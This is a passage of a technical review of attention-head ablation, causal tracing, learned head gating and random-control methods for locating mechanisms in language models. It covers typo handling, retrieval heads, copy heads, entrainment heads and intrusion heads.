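| Model | Heads removed | Fall in accuracy, clean text | Fall in accuracy, one typing error | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
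| Gemma 2 2B | Typo heads | 0.19 | 0.11 | −0.08 |
| | Random heads | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.07 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Typo heads | 0.11 | 0.12 | +0.01 |
| | Random heads | 0.20 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Typo heads | 0.31 | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| | Random heads | 0.65 | 0.62 | −0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Typo heads | 0.54 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| | Random heads | 0.03 | 0.04 | +0.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Typo heads | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.06 |
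| | Random heads | 0.45 | 0.39 | −0.06 |

The interactions for typo heads are, on the whole, no more positive than those for random heads. In Gemma 2 2B, removing typo heads did more damage than removing random ones, but the extra damage was about the same on clean text as on text with typos. The typo heads therefore seem important to the task in general, with no special role in handling typos. Tsuji and colleagues had suggested, based on the greater damage, that small models actively use these heads to fix errors.

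The choice of questions probably pushed the interactions below zero. Tsuji and colleagues selected definitions that the intact model answered correctly, so its accuracy on clean text was 1.00 and could only fall. With a typing error, the model already got some answers wrong, and an ablation could correct some of them by chance. In the other five models, both ablations reduced accuracy on clean text to 0.18 or less. The interactions in those models mean little, because accuracy on either text could hardly fall any further.

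Removing random heads sometimes did far more damage than removing typo heads, as in Gemma 2 27B. Tsuji and colleagues ran each experiment once, so an unlucky draw of 22 random heads may explain this. Averaging over many draws, preferably from the same layers as the typo heads, would give a fairer control.

The evidence for typo neurons in the feed-forward blocks is somewhat stronger. In three of the four Qwen models, removing these neurons lowered accuracy by 0.04 to 0.05 more on misspelled text than on clean text, while removing random neurons produced no such difference. In the other seven models, this difference was zero or slightly negative.

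All the models had many typo neurons in the middle 60% of their layers. Gemma 2 also had many near the beginning, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many near the end. When Gemma 2 answered correctly despite an error, more typo neurons were active at a relative depth of 20% to 40%. These distributions show where neurons respond to errors but not which layers repair them, because, as Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge, their method cannot separate components that fix errors from components that errors disrupt. For example, one of Gemma 2 9B's typo heads normally tracks sentence boundaries and appears simply to malfunction.

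### Causal tracing

Causal tracing reverses the approach. Instead of removing part of a model that is reading corrupted text, the experimenter puts one healthy internal state back. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to study how GPT-2 XL completes factual statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is "Seattle". It takes three runs:

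1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt, and the experimenter records every internal state.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, the experimenter adds the same noise but resets the residual stream at one layer and one position to its value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

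If $P$ is the probability of the right answer, the total effect of the corruption and the indirect effect of one state are

$$\text{TE} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

A fourth run is unnecessary because putting a clean state into a clean run would give the same result as the first run.

Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject recovered the most at layer 15 of 48, where it regained 8.7 points, or 47% of the loss. States at the last token of the prompt also had large effects in late layers, as expected just before a prediction.

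Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks separately. At the last subject token, feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They propose that middle feed-forward blocks retrieve facts about the subject and that attention in higher layers copies them to the final position.

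One test restored an early state while holding later feed-forward blocks at that position to their outputs from the corrupted run. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost most of its effect, while restoring them in higher layers lost little. Holding attention outputs fixed produced no similar change. This suggests that early states help mainly by giving the middle feed-forward blocks a usable input.

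*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same division between an early site, mainly in feed-forward blocks, and a late site dominated by attention. It studies four newer models that fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right. To compare prompts, it expresses recovery as a percentage of the original loss, $100 \times \text{IE}/\text{TE}$. When tracing individual blocks, it restores several neighbouring layers together because restoring one layer usually makes little difference.

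A peak in causal tracing does not identify the layer that performed the computation, because the restored residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have added at that position. Layer 15 may simply be where most of the necessary information is present and attention has not yet copied it elsewhere. Restoring a component also tests something different from removing it. If either of two heads can supply a missing name, restoring one may recover the answer, even though removing that head from an intact model would not hurt its performance.

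Chan and colleagues replaced or shuffled 30% of the tokens in GPT-2 small's input, then restored single heads by giving each its output from the clean run. They measured how much of the lost performance returned. Restoring heads that tend to promote the token they attend to recovered the most performance. The rank correlation between this copying tendency and recovered loss was 0.73 for replaced tokens and 0.51 for shuffled tokens, after accounting for the head's layer and the size of its weights. The result holds within layers as well as between them, but Chan and colleagues caution that it does not prove copying itself causes the recovery.

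### Layer-by-layer tests on corrupted text

Garg and Beck came closer to measuring how each layer affects performance on corrupted text in their small models. They ablated 4, 6 or all 8 heads in one layer at a time while the models continued corrupted number sequences. Average accuracy across layers stayed close to the intact model's, but that average could hide an essential layer. For example, if ablating one layer's heads in a 10-layer model reduced accuracy from 80% to zero, and ablating heads in any other layer had no effect, the average would still be 72%.

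The experiments on pretrained models with up to 32 billion parameters restored clean states and did not ablate heads. A simple classifier trained to predict from the state after the first layer whether the model would fail on a corrupted prompt had an average AUC of 0.78. The first layer's state therefore contains some information about whether the model will fail, though the failure may develop much later.

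*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) describes a test that ablates attention one layer at a time by replacing all 16 heads in the layer with their average outputs. The test uses prompts with original names and prompts with swapped names. On swapped prompts, the intact model used the name as a shortcut 66.9% of the time. Ablating layer 12 lowered this rate most, to 54.7%, and ablating layer 0, 2, 10, 11 or 15 also lowered it by at least five percentage points. With layer 12 ablated, accuracy on prompts with the original names was 85.0%.

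These figures do not give an interaction, because one measures a shortcut and the other measures accuracy. Swapping names also changes what a prompt means, while a typing error usually does not. Blocking attention to the names in any single layer did not reproduce the effect of blocking it across four layers, which suggests that several layers can carry the same information. Measuring the interaction one layer at a time could therefore miss a repair process spread over neighbouring layers.

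The following table shows how much of the four-cell design each ablation study covers.

| Study | Models | Text conditions and scores | Depth of the ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, GPT-D | GPT-2 small | All four cells, but different speakers | Single layers and combinations |
| emilyzfliu | GPT-2 small | No correction for damage on clean text | Selected single heads |
| Tsuji and colleagues | Ten models released in 2024 | All four cells, with random heads as a control | Heads from all layers together |
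| Garg and Beck | Models with 4 and 10 layers | Ablation result on corrupted sequences | One layer at a time, then averaged |
| *Deneb-Vritra* | A model with 16 heads per layer | Original and swapped names, scored differently | One layer at a time |

None of these studies provides a layer-by-layer interaction profile for a recent general-purpose language model. Producing one would require no new training and, with 20 random sets of heads in each of 32 layers, would take $2 \times (1 + 32 \times 20) = 1{,}282$ passes over the scored text. Another 641 passes on Tsuji and colleagues' correctly spelled but differently tokenized text would show whether a layer's heads respond to the spelling error or only to the extra tokens.

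## Removing chosen heads to test what they do

Removing random sets of heads from each layer shows how much a model depends on that layer's attention, but not what any particular head does. To learn that, researchers use targeted ablation. They propose a role for a few heads, remove those heads and check whether the model loses the ability that role supports.

### What a targeted ablation has to show

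Suppose we claim that five heads copy names from earlier in a text. Removing them should make the model worse at repeating names but have little effect on abilities that don't involve names, such as choosing the right verb form. Removing five random heads should harm name copying less. The table shows invented results for this test, measured as the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Heads removed | Copying names | Choosing verb forms |
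|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 40 | 5 |
| Five random heads | 6 | 4 |

Removing the chosen heads lowered accuracy by 34 points more than removing the random ones on names and 1 point more on verbs, a difference of 33 points. If removing the chosen heads had lowered accuracy on verbs by 38 points, the difference would be $(40-6)-(38-4)=0$. The heads would then contribute to the model's accuracy, but there would be no evidence that they specialise in names. Ryu's head (0,10) in GPT-2 is a case of this kind, since removing it raised the loss at the verb whether or not the noun fitted.

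A successful test of this kind shows that the heads are necessary for the ability. To show that they are sufficient, the experimenter removes all the other heads and checks whether the ability survives. Nur'aini and colleagues' knockout score measures necessity, and their faithfulness score measures sufficiency.

A head can be necessary for a behavior or sufficient for it without being both. If two heads both copy names and either one is enough, each is sufficient given the remaining components, but neither is necessary. A first-layer head that joins the fragments of a name may be necessary for answering questions about that person, but it is not sufficient. Self-repair, in which other components compensate for a removed head, can also hide that the head was necessary.

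### Induction heads and retrieval heads

The induction head is the standard example of a head with a known role. Elhage and colleagues described it in 2021, and Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied it in larger models in 2022. It continues a sequence that has occurred earlier in the text. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, an induction head at the second "Ada" attends to "Lovelace" and raises the probability that the model predicts "Lovelace" next.

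A previous-token head in a lower layer adds information to the residual stream at "Lovelace" that "Ada" came just before it. The induction head finds the position with this information and copies the token at that position. An induction head of this type therefore cannot be in the first layer. Removing the previous-token head would also stop the copying, even though that head does not predict "Lovelace" itself, so losing the ability does not show which step the removed head performs.

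Retrieval heads, which Wenhao Wu and colleagues identified in 2024, copy facts from long texts. To find them, researchers hide a sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text (the haystack) and ask a question that only the needle answers. They then score each head by how often its largest attention weight falls on the needle token that the model is generating at that moment:

$$\text{RS}_h = \frac{\text{needle tokens that the model copies while head } h \text{ attends most to them}}{\text{all tokens in the needle}}$$

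A head that does this for 12 of a needle's 20 tokens scores 0.6. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) recount that masking the 50 strongest retrieval heads lowered performance by up to 50% on tasks with step-by-step reasoning.

### Masking retrieval heads in Qwen and Llama

Patel and colleagues extended the work to several languages and two models from 2024, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They also defined a second type of head, the retrieval-transition head. In its test, the needle is in one language and the answer is in another, so a head scores when it attends to the word whose translation the model is generating.

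Transition heads and retrieval heads tend to be in different layers of Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers. The strongest transition heads are mostly in layers 14 to 23. Of the 50 strongest retrieval heads, 18 are in the last three layers, compared with about five if 50 heads were picked at random.

They masked 25 heads at a time, about 3% of the heads in Qwen and 2% in Llama, by changing the attention scores before the softmax. The question and the answer were now in the same language. The table gives scores averaged over three to five languages for MGSM (school mathematics), MMLU-ProX (multiple-choice reasoning) and MLQA (finding an answer in a passage).

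| Model and test | Intact | 25 random heads masked | 25 retrieval heads masked | 25 transition heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, MGSM | 24.7 | 23.3 | 19.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU-ProX | 36.6 | 36.1 | 28.8 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MLQA | 17.5 | 18.6 | 13.0 | 9.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MGSM | 60.7 | 52.0 | 38.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-ProX | 29.3 | 25.5 | 12.1 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLQA | 41.8 | 42.8 | 37.0 | 31.7 |

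Masking either kind of chosen head did more damage than masking random heads in every row, which is good evidence that both kinds matter. But masking random heads also lowered Llama's MGSM score, by 8.7 points on average and by 20.8 points in Swahili, where masking retrieval heads lowered it by 29.2. Most of the damage in Swahili could therefore come from losing any 25 heads.

The evidence that these heads play their proposed roles is weaker than the evidence that they are important. If retrieval heads mainly find facts in a passage, masking them should do the most harm on MLQA. In Llama, however, masking them removed 12% of the MLQA score but 59% of the MMLU-ProX score. This may be because a model reasoning step by step has to keep retrieving its own earlier steps, and each failure affects the steps that follow.

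Masking the transition heads lowered Llama's English MGSM score from 73.2 to 3.6, even though these heads should matter least when the model works entirely in English. On MLQA, masking them lowered the score by 17.2 points in English but only 2.4 in German. Patel and colleagues conclude that the heads translate from an internal, language-independent form into whatever language the model is using, including English. Another explanation is that the model needs these heads to write coherent text at all.

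An analysis of Qwen's mistakes gives some support to the second explanation. On 1,738 German MMLU-ProX questions that the model got wrong under both kinds of masking, 64% of its answers without transition heads were incoherent, often repetitive or looping, compared with 13% without retrieval heads. Another language model sorted the mistakes, and a human annotator agreed with it on 78% of a sample of 50 mistakes.

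### Copy heads in three small models

Heads with the same apparent role can be arranged differently across models. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) studied how models with one to three billion parameters finish a worked solution to a school mathematics problem. Each model received the solution up to a marker that introduces the final answer and only had to produce the answer.

The models mostly copied the last number in the solution. When Liu replaced the correct final number with a wrong one and left the earlier steps intact, accuracy fell to about 8% in Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and to 1% in Gemma 2 2B. When he cut the solution off before that number, Qwen's accuracy rose to 40%. So Qwen could complete some of the calculations but did not when there was a number to copy.

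To find the heads responsible, Liu ranked heads by how strongly they attended to the correct answer from the last position before the model's reply. He then zeroed them on different problems. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the model | 512 | 208 | 336 |
| Accuracy of the intact model | 99.0% | 69.7% | 100% |
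| Five top-ranked heads zeroed | −20.0 | −4.9 | 0 |
| Five random heads zeroed | 0 | +1.2 | 0 |
| Most harmful single head zeroed | 0 | −19.4 | 0 |

In Llama, the copy heads are in layers 10 to 15 (counting from zero), the last six of its 16 layers. Removing one head at a time did not lower accuracy, but removing five did, so other heads apparently compensate when one is missing. The kind of mistake also changed. In 14 of the 21 problems the damaged model got wrong, its answer was two or three times the correct number. Liu takes this as a sign that the model had switched from copying to recalculating.

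Qwen's copying is spread across many heads. Removing five had no effect, but accuracy collapsed once about 14 to 17 were removed, or 4% to 5% of the model's heads. An experiment that stopped at five would have wrongly suggested that these heads play no part in copying.

In Gemma, the damage is concentrated in one head in layer 14 of 26, again counting from zero. Removing that head alone did four times as much damage as removing the top five together. Either the attention ranking left the head out of the top five, or removing the other four reversed most of the damage. Under mean ablation, removing the same head did only 0.5 points of damage, so most of its apparent importance came from setting its output to zero, which is abnormal for the model.

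Liu reports that removing larger sets of heads still had an effect under mean ablation. Removing 20 heads caused a loss of 52 points in Gemma and 33.5 in Qwen. In Llama the largest loss was 6.5 points, about a third of the loss from zeroing five heads, so mean ablation gives weaker evidence of localised copying in Llama, which had been the clearest case.

The shortcut may also be specific to small models. When Liu inserted a wrong number at the end of a correct solution, the small Llama and Qwen models copied it 87% to 95% of the time. Qwen2.5 7B copied it less than 10% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B copied it about 5% to 32% of the time, depending on the number inserted.

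### A learned gate for every head

Choosing heads by their attention requires a theory of what the relevant heads attend to. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, avoid this by learning a gate $G_{l,h}$ between 0 and 1 for every head. The gate multiplies the head's output just before the output projection:

$$\tilde z^{l,h} = G_{l,h}\, z^{l,h}$$

Voita and colleagues also trained gates, but their translation model's weights could adapt at the same time. Nam and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust only the gates, to minimise

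$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{l,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{l,h})$$

The first term is the loss on the correct text $y$ given the prompt $x$. The function $\sigma^{-1}$ increases with the gate, so a positive $\lambda$ pushes gates open and a negative one pushes them shut. The researchers limit this push so that the first term determines the value of any gate that affects the task.

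The method first fits the gates with $\lambda = 0$, then fits them twice more from that starting point, once with positive $\lambda$ to get $G^+$ and once with negative $\lambda$ to get $G^-$. Comparing $G^+$ and $G^-$ separates heads that the task needs from heads whose gates stay open only because nothing closes them.

| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ |
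| Interfering | Low | Low | $1-G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+(1-G^-)$ |

For example, a head with $G^+ = 0.98$ and $G^- = 0.03$ has an irrelevance score of $0.98 \times 0.97 = 0.95$. Slight pressure in either direction opens or closes its gate almost fully, and the loss hardly changes.

Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters. On questions about syntax and common sense, about a quarter of the heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5, and over 60% were irrelevant. On mathematics, 53% were facilitating. They then switched gates fully on or off. Removing facilitating heads lowered the probability of the correct text, and removing interfering heads raised it, as the scores predicted.

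However, the heads' roles changed from one fit to the next. The table shows how often a head in Llama 3.1 8B reached a facilitation score of 0.5 in ten fits that differed only in their random seed.

| Task | Facilitating in every fit | Facilitating in at least one fit |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

Duplicate heads would produce this pattern, because if either of two heads can do a job, one fit may keep the first and another may keep the second. A facilitating head therefore belongs to at least one set of heads that is sufficient for the task, but the intact model may not need it. Heads that are facilitating in every fit are much more likely to be necessary.

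A variant of the method fits the gates to preserve one ability while destroying a related one. Nam and colleagues used it on simple word tasks, such as turning a singular noun into a plural. They prompted Llama 3.2 3B with either ten examples or a written instruction and one example. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth.

With gates meant to disable instruction following, accuracy on plurals fell from 98% to 0 when the prompt contained an instruction, but only to 92% when it contained examples. Gates meant to disable learning from examples had the reverse effect, although they also reduced accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. Being able to damage either ability while largely sparing the other is stronger evidence of separate mechanisms than being able to damage only one, which might be the harder of the two. The separation here was incomplete and varied between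 tasks. Accuracy held up well on three of the six tasks when the gates were meant to preserve instruction following, and on four when they were meant to preserve learning from examples.

### Entrainment heads and unrelated statements

Targeted ablation can also test whether particular heads make a model vulnerable to bad inputs. In the next two studies, the prompt contains something that distracts the model from the question, but no typing errors or shuffled words.

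One form of distraction is contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to give higher probability to words that have already appeared in the prompt. If "Paris is part of France" precedes a question about which country Tokyo is in, the probability of "France" rises. Jingcheng Niu and colleagues described the effect for single tokens in 2025 and traced it to a small set of heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the measurement to whole sentences. For a context sentence $c$ and a question $q$, entrainment is the average rise in log probability per token when $c$ is in the prompt:

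$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i}\Big[\log P(c_i \mid c, q, c_{<i}) - \log P(c_i \mid q, c_{<i})\Big]$$

To find the heads responsible, Liu and Chu trained a mask, a set of on-off gates for the heads, for each of 16 kinds of fact, such as which country a city is in. Training penalised a model for favouring the context sentence over the answer it gave without context. It also penalised switching off more heads and changing the model's predictions when there was no context. The heads that at least 8 of the 16 masks switched off formed a shared set of 2% to 4% of a model's heads. The table gives averages over base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

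| Heads masked | Entrainment (nats per token) | Accuracy, question alone | Accuracy, statement before the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random, as many as in the shared set | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| A separate set for each kind of fact | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |
| Shared set | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |

Entrainment of 2.02 nats means the statement multiplied the probability of each of its tokens by about 7.5 on average. Masking the shared heads reduced this factor to 3, while masking random heads left it almost unchanged. Training directly targeted this preference but not accuracy, so the effect on accuracy is more informative than the large fall in entrainment.

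On degraded text, masking the shared heads lowered accuracy by 2.3 points when the prompt contained only the question but raised it by 3.8 points when a distracting statement was also present, an interaction of −6.1 points. Masking random heads gave an interaction of about −2 points. The shared heads therefore on balance reduce accuracy when the distracting statement is present, and part of that effect is specific to them.

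Eliminating entrainment was not the best way to restore accuracy. Masking the separate sets of heads removed nearly all entrainment, but it raised accuracy by only 1.4 points with the statement present and lowered it by 6.8 points without it. In the base version of Gemma, masking the shared heads raised accuracy with the statement from 7.8% to only 9.3%, so most of that model's difficulty must have another cause.

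### Intrusion heads and attention to an irrelevant prefix

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied statements unrelated to the question. In their example, putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. Putting "The capital of France is Paris" there instead raised it by 1.8, apparently because the sentence serves as an example of the task. Blocking all extra context would therefore also remove context that can help.

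In a first attempt at repair, the researchers replaced the outputs of all middle-layer heads at the last position with their values from a prompt without the prefix. This restored 41% to 90% of the lost logit. When the prefix contained the answer, though, the same replacement removed 45% to 87% of the benefit.

They then searched for individual heads that attend to the irrelevant prefix and contribute less to the right answer when it is present. The intrusion score multiplies the two and averages over $N$ prompts:

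$$s_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_h^{(i)} \max\!\big(0,\; \text{DE}_h^{\text{without prefix}} - \text{DE}_h^{\text{with prefix}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_h$ is the share of head $h$'s attention from the last position that goes to the prefix, and $\text{DE}_h$ is the head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit.

Kukreja and colleagues split the output of these heads into a part $p$ that comes from the prefix and a part $u$ that comes from everywhere else. The prefix part promoted words such as "Computers" but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin", the right answer. "Berlin" lost support because $u$ shrank. Deleting a whole head would also remove $u$, which still supports the answer.

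They therefore leave the head in place and block only its attention from the last position to the prefix. The softmax then redistributes the blocked attention, and for a head whose input is otherwise unchanged the output becomes

$$\tilde a_h = \frac{u_h}{1-\pi_h}$$

Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit of "Berlin" without the prefix. With the prefix, it puts 40% of its attention on the prefix, so its contribution to "Berlin" falls to 0.6 and it adds 0.5 to "Computers". Deleting the head removes both contributions. Masking its attention to the prefix removes the 0.5 and redistributes that attention to the other tokens, which divides the 0.6 by 0.6 and brings the contribution to "Berlin" back to 1.0. This redistribution makes this kind of mask a messy test of a head's role, but it is useful here because it restores the head's contribution to "Berlin".

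Kukreja and colleagues used factual questions to choose about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, and excluded heads that retrieve useful evidence. They applied the same masks to four models with seven to eight billion parameters on four other benchmarks with distracting material. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy the models recovered.

| Benchmark | About 10 heads masked | Top 20 heads masked, including dual-use heads |
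|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC (mathematics) | 57.3% | 28.8% |
| GSM-IC (mathematics) | 58.5% | 27.8% |
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 48.5% | 29.5% |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 63.3% | 35.9% |

Masking more heads recovered only about half as much, because the larger set included heads that also attend to helpful context. Replacing the entire residual stream at the last position in one layer with its value from the prompt without the distraction recovered 97.6% on average. This replacement requires a clean version of the prompt, which a user with a noisy prompt does not have. Masking instead requires someone to specify which part of the prompt to block.

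Intrusion heads also appear to differ from entrainment heads. Both kinds promote words from the prompt, but none of the 20 highest-scoring intrusion heads were in the entrainment set that the researchers compared them with. Two groups of heads can therefore behave similarly without being the same heads. A single head may also have more than one role. Some heads copied a word when an earlier match pointed to it, as induction heads do, but still copied it more weakly when the researchers removed the match.

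### Weak random controls

All these tests depend on the comparison with random heads, and a single random set can be badly misleading. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) examines this problem in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text. To find "visual heads", researchers often rank heads by how much they attend to the relevant part of an image. Kadir and Sonntag built 12 such rankings and took the top 100 heads, about 9% of the model's total, from each.

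The researchers first tried to steer the model by forcing each set of heads to attend to one part of an image. They measured how much more likely the correct answer became when the heads attended to the right part instead of a wrong one. Individual random sets from the same layers scored from −0.34 to +0.84, and none of the 12 chosen sets did significantly better than its random counterparts. With only one random set for comparison, the chosen heads could have looked much better or much worse than random, depending on which set was drawn.

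A better procedure is to draw many random sets and find the chosen set's rank among them. If $b$ of $R$ random sets do at least as well, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is $1/21 \approx 0.048$. This is just low enough for one claim at the 5% level but not for twelve, because the strictest correction for twelve claims requires a p-value of at most $0.05/12 \approx 0.0042$. Reaching that threshold requires at least 239 random sets, and Kadir and Sonntag used 250 for their two strongest candidates.

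Those two candidates passed a different test, which involved blocking the heads' attention to the image. This lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.116 for one set and 0.126 for the other, after subtracting any drop with an unrelated image. All 250 random sets produced smaller drops, averaging close to zero.

To check for generic damage, they also blocked sets of heads chosen to be disruptive, including whole layers and random sets of 200 or 400 heads. These scored at most 0.025. The 100 heads that attended most to images scored −0.002, so strong attention to something is poor evidence that the model uses it.

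The results also depend on how heads are ranked. Measuring attention from different positions in the prompt, such as the question's words instead of the last token, changed about half of the 100 selected heads. In this model, only sets chosen by attention from the question's words or the generated answer showed any sign of being necessary. Sets chosen by attention from the last token showed none, at least in the main test. Liu ranked copy heads by attention from the last position, so a different ranking might have found other heads, though his models handle only text.

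Random sets of heads should also come from the same layers as the chosen heads. This is especially important when the chosen heads cluster in one part of the model. In Qwen2.5 7B, for example, the strongest retrieval heads cluster near the end.

### Masks that miss important components

Sufficiency tests are also limited because they usually remove every head outside the proposed set at once, which is only one of many possible ablations. Suppose two of the outside heads cancel, one adding 5 to the right answer's logit and the other subtracting 5. Removing both changes nothing, so the proposed set passes the test, but removing only the first would ruin the prediction.

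Random masks would detect that pair quickly, since a mask that removes each head with a probability of one half separates the pair half the time. They would miss other arrangements, such as an essential function that any one of ten outside heads can perform, because a random mask removes all ten only once in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ draws on average. Qin and colleagues' four feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.2 1B are a similar case.

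Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set a stricter standard. A set of components is sufficient for an input only if the output survives every possible ablation of the others, including partial ones. For a set of heads $C$, the requirement would be

$$\max_{S \,\subseteq\, \text{heads outside } C} \big[\mathcal{L}(S) - \mathcal{L}(\varnothing)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

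where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerated rise in loss. Nobody can check every case, since 449 heads outside a set have $2^{449}$ subsets. Instead of sampling subsets at random, as an earlier version of the method did, Bushnaq and colleagues search for the ablation that does the most damage. If even that one is harmless, the claim of sufficiency is much safer.

The standard may be too strict for some purposes. Removing the most damaging combination of other heads could create an internal state that no text would produce, so a set of heads could fail the test even though it performs the whole task in normal use. But the claim that the other heads are irrelevant does imply that any combination of them can be removed without affecting the task.

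Bushnaq and colleagues applied the idea to pieces of weight matrices instead of heads. They split each matrix into a sum of simple parts,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

where each $U_c V_c^{\top}$ is the product of two vectors, and trained the split so that as few parts as possible are necessary for any one input. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the parts from the attention layers typically spanned several heads. Attention to the previous token, the first step in an induction head's work, was one of the behaviours they found spread across heads.

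A single head may therefore be the wrong unit for some claims. If a computation uses a small part of each of six heads, removing one head damages it only slightly, and removing all six also damages whatever else those heads do. The evidence for this so far comes from a very small model, and in Llama 3.2 1B a few whole heads, the copy heads, still account for a measurable share of an ability.
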